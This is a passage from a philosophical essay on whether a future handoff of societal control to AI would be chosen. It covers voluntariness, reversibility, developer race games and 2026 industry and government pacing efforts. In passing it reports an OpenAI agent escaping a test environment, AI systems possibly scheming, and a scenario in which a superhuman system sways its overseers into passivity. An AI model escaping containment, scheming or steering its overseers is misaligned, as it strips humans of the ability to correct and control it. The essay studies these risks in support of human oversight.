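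Colburn also denies that moral reasons can make a choice involuntary. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond may think that walking on is out of the question, but he still jumps in voluntarily. Olsaretti accepted most of what Colburn wrote about beliefs, but she disagreed on this point. In the abstract of her reply, which the Diversity Reading List reproduces, she argues that the moral character of options should affect whether a choice is voluntary. Colburn's version works better for handoffs. If moral reasons could make a choice involuntary, an executive who gave an AI system control of a company because he felt a duty to speed up medical research could disclaim responsibility for it, and he would have a better excuse if his conviction were stronger.

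Colburn argues in a footnote that an alcoholic may feel he has no alternative to giving up drinking, because heavy drinking will eventually kill him. But one more drink probably wouldn't kill him, so he abstains today voluntarily. Officials who say they can't manage without AI are often in a similar position. Their ministry might collapse without AI for twenty years, but it could usually turn down this month's extension with little harm. By this reasoning, most small delegations are voluntary, even if the officials think the accumulated total is unavoidable.

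### The sleeping man on the ship

The islanders never voted on the hospital's new system. Someone might argue that they accept it by staying on the island and going to the hospital when they fall ill. Locke argued similarly that people who never expressly agreed to obey a government tacitly consent to its authority by living in the country and using its roads.

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume rejected the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He argued that a poor peasant who "knows no foreign language or manners" and lives on each day's wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and would drown if he jumped off. The man's staying aboard doesn't show that he consents to the captain's rule.

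The comparison fits a drift to AI especially well, because most people would be asleep when they came aboard. They would learn that software decides on their loans, medical care and benefits only after it had begun to. Those who objected could give up AI in their private lives, but they would still be on the ship. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, mentions some easy personal refusals, such as not generating pointless images. But in *Down with AI doom* (2026) she also notes that technology is "used on us" as well as by us. An AI system may assess a woman's tax return even if she has never opened a chatbot.

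Hume's objection depends on how hard it is to leave. If a nearby human-run bank charges the same fees, a customer who stays with an AI-run bank has shown a preference. But she has chosen only her own bank and hasn't agreed that AI should run the banking system, just as Ithaca's drivers didn't agree to lose their train.

In his essay, Hume allowed that consent might be implied when a man thinks the matter depends on his choice. But most people think they owe allegiance to a government because they were born under it, and it would be absurd to infer that they chose it when they don't think they had a choice. For the same reason, people who say nothing against a transfer to AI because they think no one could prevent it have not consented to it.

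### The "silent consensus"

Some people in the AI industry apparently expect machines to replace people as the driving force behind society. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called this view a "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said its adherents share "the intuition that it is inevitable" but don't agree that it would be good. Ball said he despises the consensus and rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy".

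No survey shows how widespread this belief is, and a silent consensus is hard to measure. But even if only a few hundred people hold it, the belief matters when judging whether a handoff was deliberate, because some of them may be the ones who decide on the handoff.

Colburn's example of two bank managers shows how a person's belief about their alternatives can affect whether they act voluntarily. A robber points a gun at Hilda and she opens the safe. The gun is empty, but she doesn't know that. Later the robber threatens Grace with a loaded gun. Grace has heard Hilda's story and thinks the gun is empty again, but she opens the safe anyway because she dislikes her employers. In Olsaretti's sense, Hilda acted non-voluntarily and Grace acted voluntarily, although only Hilda could safely have refused.

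Neither Hilda nor Grace made the kind of choice that a deliberate handoff requires. Hilda had an alternative but didn't know about it, and Grace only thought she had one. Wall describes someone like Grace, who weighs several options, picks one, and then learns that it was the only one available. He thinks this person would rightly feel that the choice had lacked something. A parliament could be in Grace's position if it voted for a handoff that AI systems would have carried out whatever the result. Executives who hand over control because they mistakenly believe it is inevitable are in Hilda's position.

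Colburn thinks a mistake like Hilda's makes the choice non-voluntary even if she could have found out the truth earlier, though she might deserve blame for not doing so. The same seems true of AI companies. If a company's leaders never looked for an alternative, their handoff was not deliberate, but they are at fault for not looking. They are also in a much better position to look than the public is.

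### When the belief makes itself true

A belief like Hilda's hides an alternative without removing it, because the gun is empty whatever she thinks. Suppose, likewise, that several mainland doctors would have moved to the island for a modest raise, but the board never advertised because its members assumed AI would soon run every hospital. The doctors were still available, and one sensible board member could have found them with a few phone calls.

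Other alternatives exist only as long as enough people expect them to. Imagine a medical school that needs 40 new students a year to stay open. A hundred qualified people would like to become doctors, but each will enroll only if they expect hospitals to go on hiring. If 70 of them expect this, the school survives and the hospitals have doctors to hire. If only 30 do, the school closes. Within a decade or so the hospitals have no one to hire and turn to AI, which appears to prove the other 70 right, even though the software and the students are equally good in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same effect in people who stop training for an occupation they expect AI to take over.

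A belief in inevitability therefore removes an alternative that depends on many people's expectations, and only hides other alternatives. It can also hide an alternative first and remove it later. In the school's last good year, the belief is false, and a government could show this by guaranteeing jobs to the next few classes. Ten years later the belief is true, at least until someone builds a new school. People looking back then may conclude that nothing could have been done, when something could have been done for years.

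Ball suggested a subtler way for an alternative to disappear when he said the industry lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future". People can't choose a way of governing alongside AI that no one has worked out, and those who regard the human role as finished have little reason to work one out.

### Whether it is simply true

People who think a transfer is inevitable have a serious argument and may be right. Ball accepts its starting point. He said researchers largely agree that AI will come to exceed human abilities, which would make it better suited to running companies and governing bodies. Proponents of the argument expect that some organizations will let AI make their decisions, if only because they are curious or in trouble, and that others will copy their success. Organizations that hold out will then matter less and less, as in Critch's story of automated companies, whether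 or not anyone wants this outcome.

Ball's main evidence against the silent consensus comes from the labor market. He said that a believer in it who was told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. The point is reasonable, but it concerns only the speed of the change, which may still happen later. Ball is also guessing at what unnamed people would have predicted, and he concedes that he could be wrong. He thinks people may have to abandon many of liberalism's basic principles if companies run by AI start to outcompete human-run ones.

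Devlin criticizes technological determinism, the idea that a technology arrives and society then adapts, because it makes change look inevitable "when it is actually a choice". She is right that people make the decisions along the way, but that doesn't show that anyone could have chosen a different result. The closing of Ithaca's railway, for example, consisted almost entirely of human choices, yet no passenger could have prevented it.

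The weakest step in the argument for inevitability is from the claim that AI will make better decisions to the claim that it will end up in control. Societies often leave decisions to people who are not the best at making them. Many countries have for centuries let juries of amateurs decide criminal cases, despite having judges with decades of experience, because they value judgment by fellow citizens. A defender of inevitability could answer that juries don't have to compete with a rival court system, and that competition will force people to give up control of AI.

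People have also turned down technology that was ready to use. Austria had finished building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf when it held a referendum in November 1978. About 50.5% voted against opening the plant, and it never opened. The vote shows that a country doesn't have to use whatever its engineers can build. It is weaker evidence that the world as a whole can refuse a technology, since other countries went on building reactors. Foreign reactors also couldn't take over Austria's economy, whereas more capable AI systems abroad conceivably might.

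The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks humans are already losing influence but that this is not inevitable, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*. His view is more plausible than either extreme, because a trend that will continue if no one acts can still be weak enough for a large effort to change.

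If the transfer is inevitable, no one will deliberately hand over control of society's direction, because no one will be able to refuse. People might welcome it, as Wendy is content in her fenced city, but that would not be evidence that they chose it. They could still make real choices about the terms, such as which systems take over, how soon, and which decisions people keep, just as they write wills even though they can't avoid death. If an executive says that a handover is inevitable and also that humanity will decide on it, the executive needs to explain which part humanity will decide.

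### Selling oneself, and selling others

The alternatives discussed so far are alternatives to handing over control. People might also have an alternative afterwards, if they can take control back. John Stuart Mill's discussion of slavery in *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic argument that this matters. Mill thought others should generally let an adult live as he chooses, because his choice is evidence of what he wants and he is usually the best person to pursue it. But someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty. Mill concluded that the reason for respecting his choices can't support a choice that ends them, and that the principle of freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free".

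Mill objects to giving up freedom permanently, not to taking risks. In the same chapter, he argues that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge that may or may not collapse, others should warn him and then let him decide. By this reasoning, a people could try a risky handoff after a proper warning, but it couldn't permanently hand over every future decision, even to an AI system that was very likely to treat it well.

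Many good choices bind the people who make them. Wall notes a strain in Mill's position, since Mill compared polygamous marriage among the Mormons of his day to slavery for the women but also thought they entered it freely. Wall resolves this by distinguishing an autonomous life in which people keep making their own decisions from one that only requires them to have once chosen, autonomously, the life they now lead. The women's lives could have been autonomous in the second sense but not the first.

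Wall prefers the idea of continuing choice, but it can't rule out every binding commitment, since making commitments is one way people direct their lives. An equal marriage also closes off options, but in his view it differs because it leaves both partners with enough of them. The same test would allow quite large permanent handoffs. If a country irrevocably let an AI system block any launch of nuclear missiles, its citizens would still decide on taxes, schools and almost everything else. A permanent handoff of all government would leave them with too few options.

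Mill's argument is about one man selling himself, but a society that hands itself over permanently also hands over its descendants. An essay in Mises Daily argues that if no one can surrender his own will by an enforceable contract, he certainly cannot surrender the rights of his descendants. It quotes the Virginia Declaration of Rights of 1776, which lists rights of which people cannot "deprive or divest their posterity". Even someone who thinks Mill was wrong, and that a man may sell himself, could still object to his selling his grandchildren.

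### Taking control back

An example from Nozick seems to favor anyone who wants control returned. You lend your bus to neighbors for a year while you are abroad. They build their lives around it, keep it in good repair, and claim a say in its use when you return. Nozick thought the claim had no merit, because the bus is yours. By the same logic, if a public lends an AI system the power to run its ministries, the company that maintains the system gains no right to keep running them, however much people depend on the system. But the public's right to take back control is of little use if the people who once ran the ministries have forgotten how and no one else has learned.

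*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists having a replacement for the AI systems as one of the things that keep delegation reversible. A statute can protect people's right to decide, but it can do little to supply that replacement, which would often be trained people.

The ministry from the earlier example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose it has 60 officials who could do the AI system's work, and would need 30 of them to take back the decisions the system now makes. A tenth of these officials leave each year, and the ministry trains no successors because the system does the work well. After six years about 32 remain. After seven there are about 29, too few to take control back, even though the minister still has the legal power to do so and no one has decided to give it up. Training three new officials a year would have kept the number above 30 indefinitely.

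Those three would also need real decisions to practice on. The officials who stay might check the system's proposals every day and still lose the ability to produce proposals themselves, put the steps in order and decide under pressure. Their reviews could sound competent for years, because they would draw on experience from before the handoff. The better the system performs, the more wasteful the training seems, so a successful handoff may be harder to reverse than a mediocre one.

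There is some evidence that skills fade this quickly. In 2025, researchers reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centers who use colonoscopies to look for growths that can become cancer. Before the centers introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. Some months later, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The researchers compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

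Lost skills can sometimes be recovered. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars when satellites made it seem unnecessary, and resumed in 2015, partly for fear that an enemy could disable the satellites. That was fairly easy because the textbooks, the instruments and plenty of older navigators were still around. A society that wanted to run its own courts or central bank after fifty years of AI control might still have the textbooks but no one with experience of the work.

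AI systems might also return decisions to people without being forced to, which is called handback. If people handed over control to get through an emergency, such as the threat of a hostile AI, the reason for doing so would end with the emergency. Well-meaning systems might be unsure what people value, and so deal only with urgent dangers and leave larger questions, such as whether to settle other planets, for people to decide later. Security is another reason for handback, because a thief who stole a copy of an AI system could run it millions of times to learn how to manipulate it, which no one can do with a human official.

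These are reasons to keep parliaments, courts and ministries working during a handoff, since the systems would need someone to hand power back to. They don't give people the power to take control back. A slave freed by a kind master is better off, but he could not have left before the master freed him. People who count on the systems to hand power back are making a second trust handoff, because they rely on the systems to return the power as well as to use it properly.

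### Whether a choice has to be revocable

Many permanent choices are plainly deliberate. A woman who gives her brother a kidney can't have it back, but she still chose to give it. Similarly, the first American states ratified a constitution that contains no procedure for leaving, after long and open debates in which several came close to refusing. If the marks of a deliberate handoff describe the moment of decision, then being able to reverse it later isn't one of them, though it would be a separate virtue.

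That view fits the generation that makes the decision better than it fits later ones. The kidney donor is the one who lives without the kidney, but a country's population is almost completely new after a century. If citizens in 2040 knowingly and freely hand over control forever, they have made a deliberate handoff, but their great-grandchildren will live under an arrangement that other people chose. The great-grandchildren's keeping it begins to count as their own choice only if they can end it. Even then, Hume's ship is a reason for caution, since they must also know that they can end it and be able to bear the consequences.

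Whether a handoff can be reversed also affects what people agreed to at the start. A board that buys an AI system for a trial year hasn't agreed to keep it for good, and might have refused if asked to. Suppose the island's contract lets the board cancel at any time, and after fifteen years it votes to do so. By then, no doctor on the island has practiced without the system, and the mainland has none to spare, so the board rescinds its vote the next morning. The board originally chose a handoff it could cancel, though perhaps from too few options, and no one ever agreed to an arrangement that the island couldn't end in practice.

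## When race pressure makes a handoff unchosen

Unlike the island's health board, which was short of doctors but had no competitors, AI companies and governments can lose their alternatives just because a rival seems likely to act. Suppose two companies each want their engineers to keep directing research, but each expects the other to let AI take over, work faster and win the market. Both might hand over control although neither wants to, and each could honestly blame the other.

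### A game with two developers

Imagine two developers, North and South, that must each decide whether to keep control of their research or hand it to AI. Neither knows the other's decision when it makes its own. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for them, all things considered, with North's number first.

| | South keeps control | South hands over |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps control | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
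| North hands over | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South keeps control, North gets 3 by keeping control too and 4 by handing over. If South hands over, North gets 0 by keeping control and 1 by handing over. Whatever South does, North does better by handing over, so handing over is its dominant choice. The same is true for South, so both hand over and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept control. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises wouldn't help, because if North believed South's promise to keep control, North would still gain by breaking its own.

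Now suppose that handing over alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a hasty handoff often goes wrong. If North is sure that South will keep control, it prefers to keep control too, which is worth 3. It hands over only out of fear that South will, and with these numbers only if it thinks the chance of that is above 50%. Assurance is enough to prevent the handoff, because if each developer could see that the other's engineers were still in charge, neither would have a reason to hand over first.

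Such fear can rest on a mistake. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, and this "missile gap" helped justify a faster American build-up. By September 1961, American intelligence analysts had satellite photographs and estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

If handing over alone is worth 4 again, assurance no longer works, because each developer would take advantage of the other's restraint. A penalty would work. If an agency takes 2 from any developer that hands over, handing over alone is worth 2, and handing over together is worth −1 each. By keeping control, North gets 3 rather than 2 if South also keeps control, and 0 rather than −1 if South hands over. Keeping control is now dominant for both developers, so each gets 3 and neither is penalized. Any penalty above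 1 would do if the agency caught every offender. With a penalty of 2, it would need to catch more than half of them.

Finally, suppose there is no penalty and handing over together is worth 4 to each developer, perhaps because two AI systems that both sides have inspected can keep agreements that people would break. Handing over alone is worth only 2, and a developer left behind still gets 0. If the developers decided together, they would now hand over, since 4 is better than 3. If they decided separately, they might not, because a developer that is confident the other will keep control does better by keeping it too. The developers would therefore use a binding agreement to bring about the handoff, rather than to prevent it as in the first game.

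### The binding test

The first and last games might look the same to an outsider, because in both, two developers announce that AI will run their research and each explains that this is in its interest. We can tell the games apart by asking whether the developers would hand over if they could bind everyone to the same course. In the first game they would keep control, which gives them 3 each, rather than hand over for 1 each, so race pressure explains the handoff. In the last game they would hand over, which gives them 4 each rather than 3, so they want the handoff for its own sake. The question has to be about a common course because almost any racer would like to be the one exception to a general halt.

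No one can directly observe whether a company would stop if its rivals did. Executives have a motive to say it would, since saying so commits them to nothing and makes them look reluctant. Their response to offers of binding limits is better evidence. People have some reason to believe a company that lobbies for inspections and penalties that would apply to itself, but little reason to believe one that praises cooperation and opposes every enforceable form of it.

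The parties may also disagree. If North is so far ahead that it would gain from a joint handoff while South would lose, North hands over by choice and South under pressure, so no single answer covers both. In other cases, a race affects when people hand over rather than whether they do. Two governments might both want AI to direct their air traffic after five years of trials, but fear of falling behind could make them do it after one. They would agree to the handoff in general but not after only one year of trials, so the question has to include the date and the safeguards.

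Binding every company and state to an agreement could itself be dangerous, because whoever could enforce it would have enormous power. In OpenAI's November 30, 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition among AI companies "helps prevent a concentration of power". Someone could reasonably prefer an unwelcome handoff to an enforcer strong enough to prevent it. Even if North and South would both gladly sign a joint handoff, the test shows only that they weren't forcing each other into it. Passing the test gives them no authority over people who had no part in the agreement.

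### How rivalry and information affect risk

Real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that choice. Each team starts with some capability and picks a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If no disaster follows, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 minus its enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. At an enmity of 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

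Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is 1, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2 without being overtaken, because the other team values the leader's win no more than a disaster and will drop all its precautions to catch up. That leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4. The follower's expected payoff from losing is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and it could get no more than that by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

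Amodei reasoned in a similar way when he called for a slowdown in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his warning that the lead of American companies over authoritarian states limits how far democracies can slow down. He expected Chinese projects to pull ahead if the companies slowed by more than their lead. This matches the model at full enmity, where the leader can slow down for safety only until its lead is gone. If both countries feared a disaster more than they feared each other, they could slow down further.

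Extra teams can add to the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and each team knows every team's capability, the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The danger falls when capability matters more than skimping on safety, because a rival then gains less by abandoning its precautions.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities increases the risk of disaster. If two fully hostile teams don't know either team's capability, the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. A team that learns it is behind has a reason to take more risks, and a team that learns it is barely ahead has to cut its own precautions in response.

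This result and the game in which assurance was enough involve different information, so they need not conflict. North needed to know what South would do, whereas the teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are. Inspectors would often have to measure strength to enforce a limit, so the same figures could worsen a race before an agreement and support the agreement afterwards.

The percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a simplified model. It assumes that there is a single winner, that everyone agrees on how dangerous each level of safety is, and that no one can make agreements or punish anyone. The model is about building AI, but "safety" could equally stand for the time people spend checking a system before they let it make decisions. A more hostile race leaves them less time to check, so they know less about what they are giving up.

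### Threats, races and a locked room

In 1705, the English Parliament passed the Alien Act to push Scotland toward a union. Unless the Scots opened negotiations or accepted England's choice of royal heir by Christmas, England would treat them as foreigners and ban imports of their cattle, linen and coal. The Scots agreed to negotiate, and their parliament ceased to exist in 1707. This was a threat, because England wanted the Scots to give something up and announced what would happen if they didn't.

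Racers put pressure on each other without wanting the other to yield. In the first game, North gets 4 if South keeps control and only 1 if South also hands it over, so North much prefers South to resist. England could have ended the pressure on the Scots by repealing its law, but North has made no demand that it could withdraw. No single developer is responsible for the pressure, though each adds to it by going faster.

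A deliberate handoff and one forced by race pressure can be hard to tell apart from inside an organization. A chief executive who wants a handoff regardless of competition might exaggerate a rival's progress to get the board's approval, and the board would believe it was responding to a race.

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen described a different way that people can be free individually but not collectively. Ten people are locked in a room with one heavy key. Any of them can pick it up and get out, but the door will then close for good on the other nine. No one happens to be trying, so each of them is free to leave, but they can't all leave. Cohen was thinking of workers who could each escape the working class, for instance by opening a shop, although only a few could do so before the opportunities ran out.

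A race is the opposite of Cohen's room, where any one prisoner can leave but they can't all leave. The developers in a race could all keep control if they acted together, but any developer that tried alone would fall to 0. An agreement among the prisoners could only settle which of them gets out, whereas an agreement among the developers could get them all what they want. When every developer says that it had no alternative, each may be right that it had none on its own, even though the group did.

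Whether that excuses them depends on what they could have done to act as a group. Racers who can't communicate are in much the same position as someone facing a natural disaster. The heads of a few AI companies know one another and meet regularly, so they have to explain what they tried. A company can also leave the race by giving up building the most advanced AI and selling something else. Like the key in Cohen's room, this would free the company but leave everyone else in the race. A country can't leave so easily if its rivals' weapons can reach it.

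### Promises made in fear

Hobbes would have denied that fear makes any of these decisions unchosen. In *Leviathan*, he argued that "fear and liberty are consistent", since a man who throws his goods overboard for fear that his ship will sink does so willingly and could refuse. Where there is no government, he thought, promises made out of fear are binding. A captive who promises a ransom for his life owes the money, and a weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one must keep it. Hobbes argued that people set up governments because they fear one another, or submit to a conqueror because they fear him, so if fear made agreements void, no one would owe obedience to any government.

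States often create institutions under threat. Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, while the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin. Most of them would have had little use for an alliance if they could have bound the Soviet Union to leave its neighbors alone, so the treaty fails the binding test. But it would be strange to say no one chose it. Legislatures debated it, Sweden faced much the same danger and stayed out, and the treaty lets members leave after its first twenty years.

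A handoff can therefore fail the binding test and still be deliberate. The test shows why the parties acted. Whether they had a real alternative is a question for theories of voluntariness, and the answer depends on how bad refusing would have been. In the first game, a developer that holds out alone gets 0. That 0 could stand for a smaller market share, in which case the developer made the handoff for profit, or for conquest by a hostile state, in which case it could hardly have refused.

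Hobbes's argument also supports some handoffs better than others. His frightened people give up their power together, to one sovereign, which removes the danger they feared. Their position is like the game in which a joint handoff is worth 4 to each side. In the first game, each side's handoff is what the other side fears, and both end up worse off. Promises alone wouldn't help the two sides, for a reason Hobbes saw. Without a power to enforce an agreement, whoever keeps it first risks betrayal. As he put it, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He was also writing about obligation, and a frightened person can owe what he promised without having wanted the bargain.

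### Emergencies and autonomous weapons

Kokotajlo suggests that leaders might hand over control to AI in an emergency, such as an arms race toward superintelligence that is about to turn into a third world war. A government may decide that its best hope is to put AI systems in charge of AI research, diplomacy and military strategy, because they are more capable than its own officials.

That government's handoff fails the binding test, because the emergency would disappear if the government could bind every country to stop racing. The government may still have decided carefully and even correctly. One reader of Kokotajlo's proposal thought giving up control could plausibly make sense if the alternatives were worse, even with a serious chance that the AI systems were scheming against people. Kokotajlo granted that the alternatives might be worse, but he didn't want people to treat such a handoff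 as reasonable just because it will probably happen.

The government may also have helped cause the emergency. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can't excuse a breach by pleading necessity if it contributed to the situation. A similar rule makes sense for handoffs. A government that raced for five years and refused every offer of mutual inspection can say that it had no choice at the end, but it had choices earlier.

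When people hand over power because of an emergency, they have also agreed to it only for that emergency. For centuries the Romans appointed dictators to deal with particular dangers, for six months at most. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, which was a different kind of transfer under the same title. Likewise, citizens who accept AI control over diplomacy to avert a war have chosen it for as long as the danger lasts. If AI control continues for decades afterwards, someone needs to ask them whether they still agree to it.

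Some reasons for an emergency handoff have nothing to do with a race. Another reader argued that people can't be trusted indefinitely with increasingly powerful weapons. Anyone who believes this might want AI to control the weapons even if every country had stopped competing. Kokotajlo mentions that the United States and China might rely on AI systems to enforce a promise to respect each other's sovereignty, since neither can trust people to keep it. If the two countries could bind themselves without AI, they would probably keep control, but if they couldn't, they might choose the handoff together. Anyone who applies the test to this case must specify whether the binding relies on AI.

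Mills reports that Amodei thought democracies might need autonomous weapons if an adversary used them first. That remark is almost enough to apply the test, because it suggests that he wouldn't want them in a world where no one had them. If democracies share that view, they are in the game where handing over alone is worth 2, and proof that their adversaries had held back would be enough for them to hold back too. An adversary that expects to win a war by being the only one with such weapons is in the original game, and only a penalty would stop it. A general who thinks autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers would want them in either case.

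Proof is hard to get, however. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but the difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If each side believes the other, this could ease the fear that makes both deploy. But neither can easily inspect the other's drones, so either could break the promise with little risk of being caught.

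### Attempts to slow down together

During 2026, people at the leading AI companies repeatedly asked for a way to slow down together. In July, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" as AI research becomes automated. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting a common pace.

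The statement is good evidence that insiders feel race pressure. It is weaker evidence that they would keep control if they could bind everyone, because they asked for the option to slow down without committing to use it. In a blunter personal comment, one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, called the situation a deadly race in which no one will stop alone and wrote that survival depends on slowing it together.

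On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step. Berkowitz recounts that within nine hours, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the general idea. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

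A lawsuit followed within a week. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying users accused the companies of violating antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs don't mind if a company slows down on its own, but they object to rivals agreeing to progress more slowly than they would under competition. North and South would need that kind of agreement. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

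The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's response in its headline. The criticism is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect today's leaders from newer competitors. Public rules with outside enforcement would be less open to that criticism than a private agreement, though the leading companies could still try to shape the rules.

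The White House instead offered a one-page accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". A moral commitment could help companies racing out of fear, but a company that expects to gain from being the only one to hand over to AI would still have a reason to do so.

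Altman and Brockman went further on November 30, in a post proposing limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to commit to the same. Taken at face value, this clearly answers the binding test, since OpenAI would keep people in control if everyone were held to that commitment.

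The proposal still lacks most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggest a common yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI had already published its own scores. If the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is right, publishing scores before anyone has agreed to a limit could make the companies that are behind take more risks. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair criticism of the proposal so far, because a limit without a number doesn't yet forbid anything. But it is too harsh on the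 idea, since a limit that loosens only after a developer proves its safeguards is still a limit.

On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. Companies would have to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic will wait 14 days for now, though that period could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

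Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic is thus willing to wait alone about a fifth as long as Amodei wants everyone to wait together. The difference gives a rough idea of how much race pressure the company feels, or at least how much it is prepared to resist.

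Companies can evidently resist that pressure at times. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. In September, OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time after one of its AI agents escaped from a test environment. According to Constantin, the company said this came "at a real competitive cost". Both companies survived, and Anthropic's shares even rose about 8% in early trading after its announcements, according to Parekh, though a single morning's trading is a poor guide to what a year's delay would cost.

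Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe. Only the first depends on a race, and it would disappear if every country could be held to a pause. The other two reasons might still lead him to oppose stopping, and it is unclear how far he would let AI take over its own development if no one were competing with Anthropic.

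Governments have made the most progress on talks. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could reduce fear by keeping an accident from looking like an attack. But at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Without rules that cover both countries, an American speed limit would bind only American companies, and by Amodei's reasoning they could slow down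 only by as much as their lead over China.

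## Human approval without human judgment

An agreement that ended the race between AI companies would remove one reason to doubt that people had chosen a handoff. Suppose a lawful body then voted on the handoff in good time, with a tolerable alternative available. All four marks of a deliberate handoff would be present, but if the members only approved what an AI system recommended, the system could still have made the choice.

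The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* shows how people can keep their powers but stop using their judgment. In October 2027, the committee hears that Agent-4 may be disloyal. Some researchers want to stop using the model, while others argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Its formal authority then grows. Its ten to twenty members, including the President, must approve any change to the AI systems' written rules, and each can read every other member's conversations with the systems.

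By July 2028, the members have almost stopped using that authority. They have learned that if they object, they only get another patient explanation, so they let Safer-4, a system far more capable than any person, negotiate the treaty with China.

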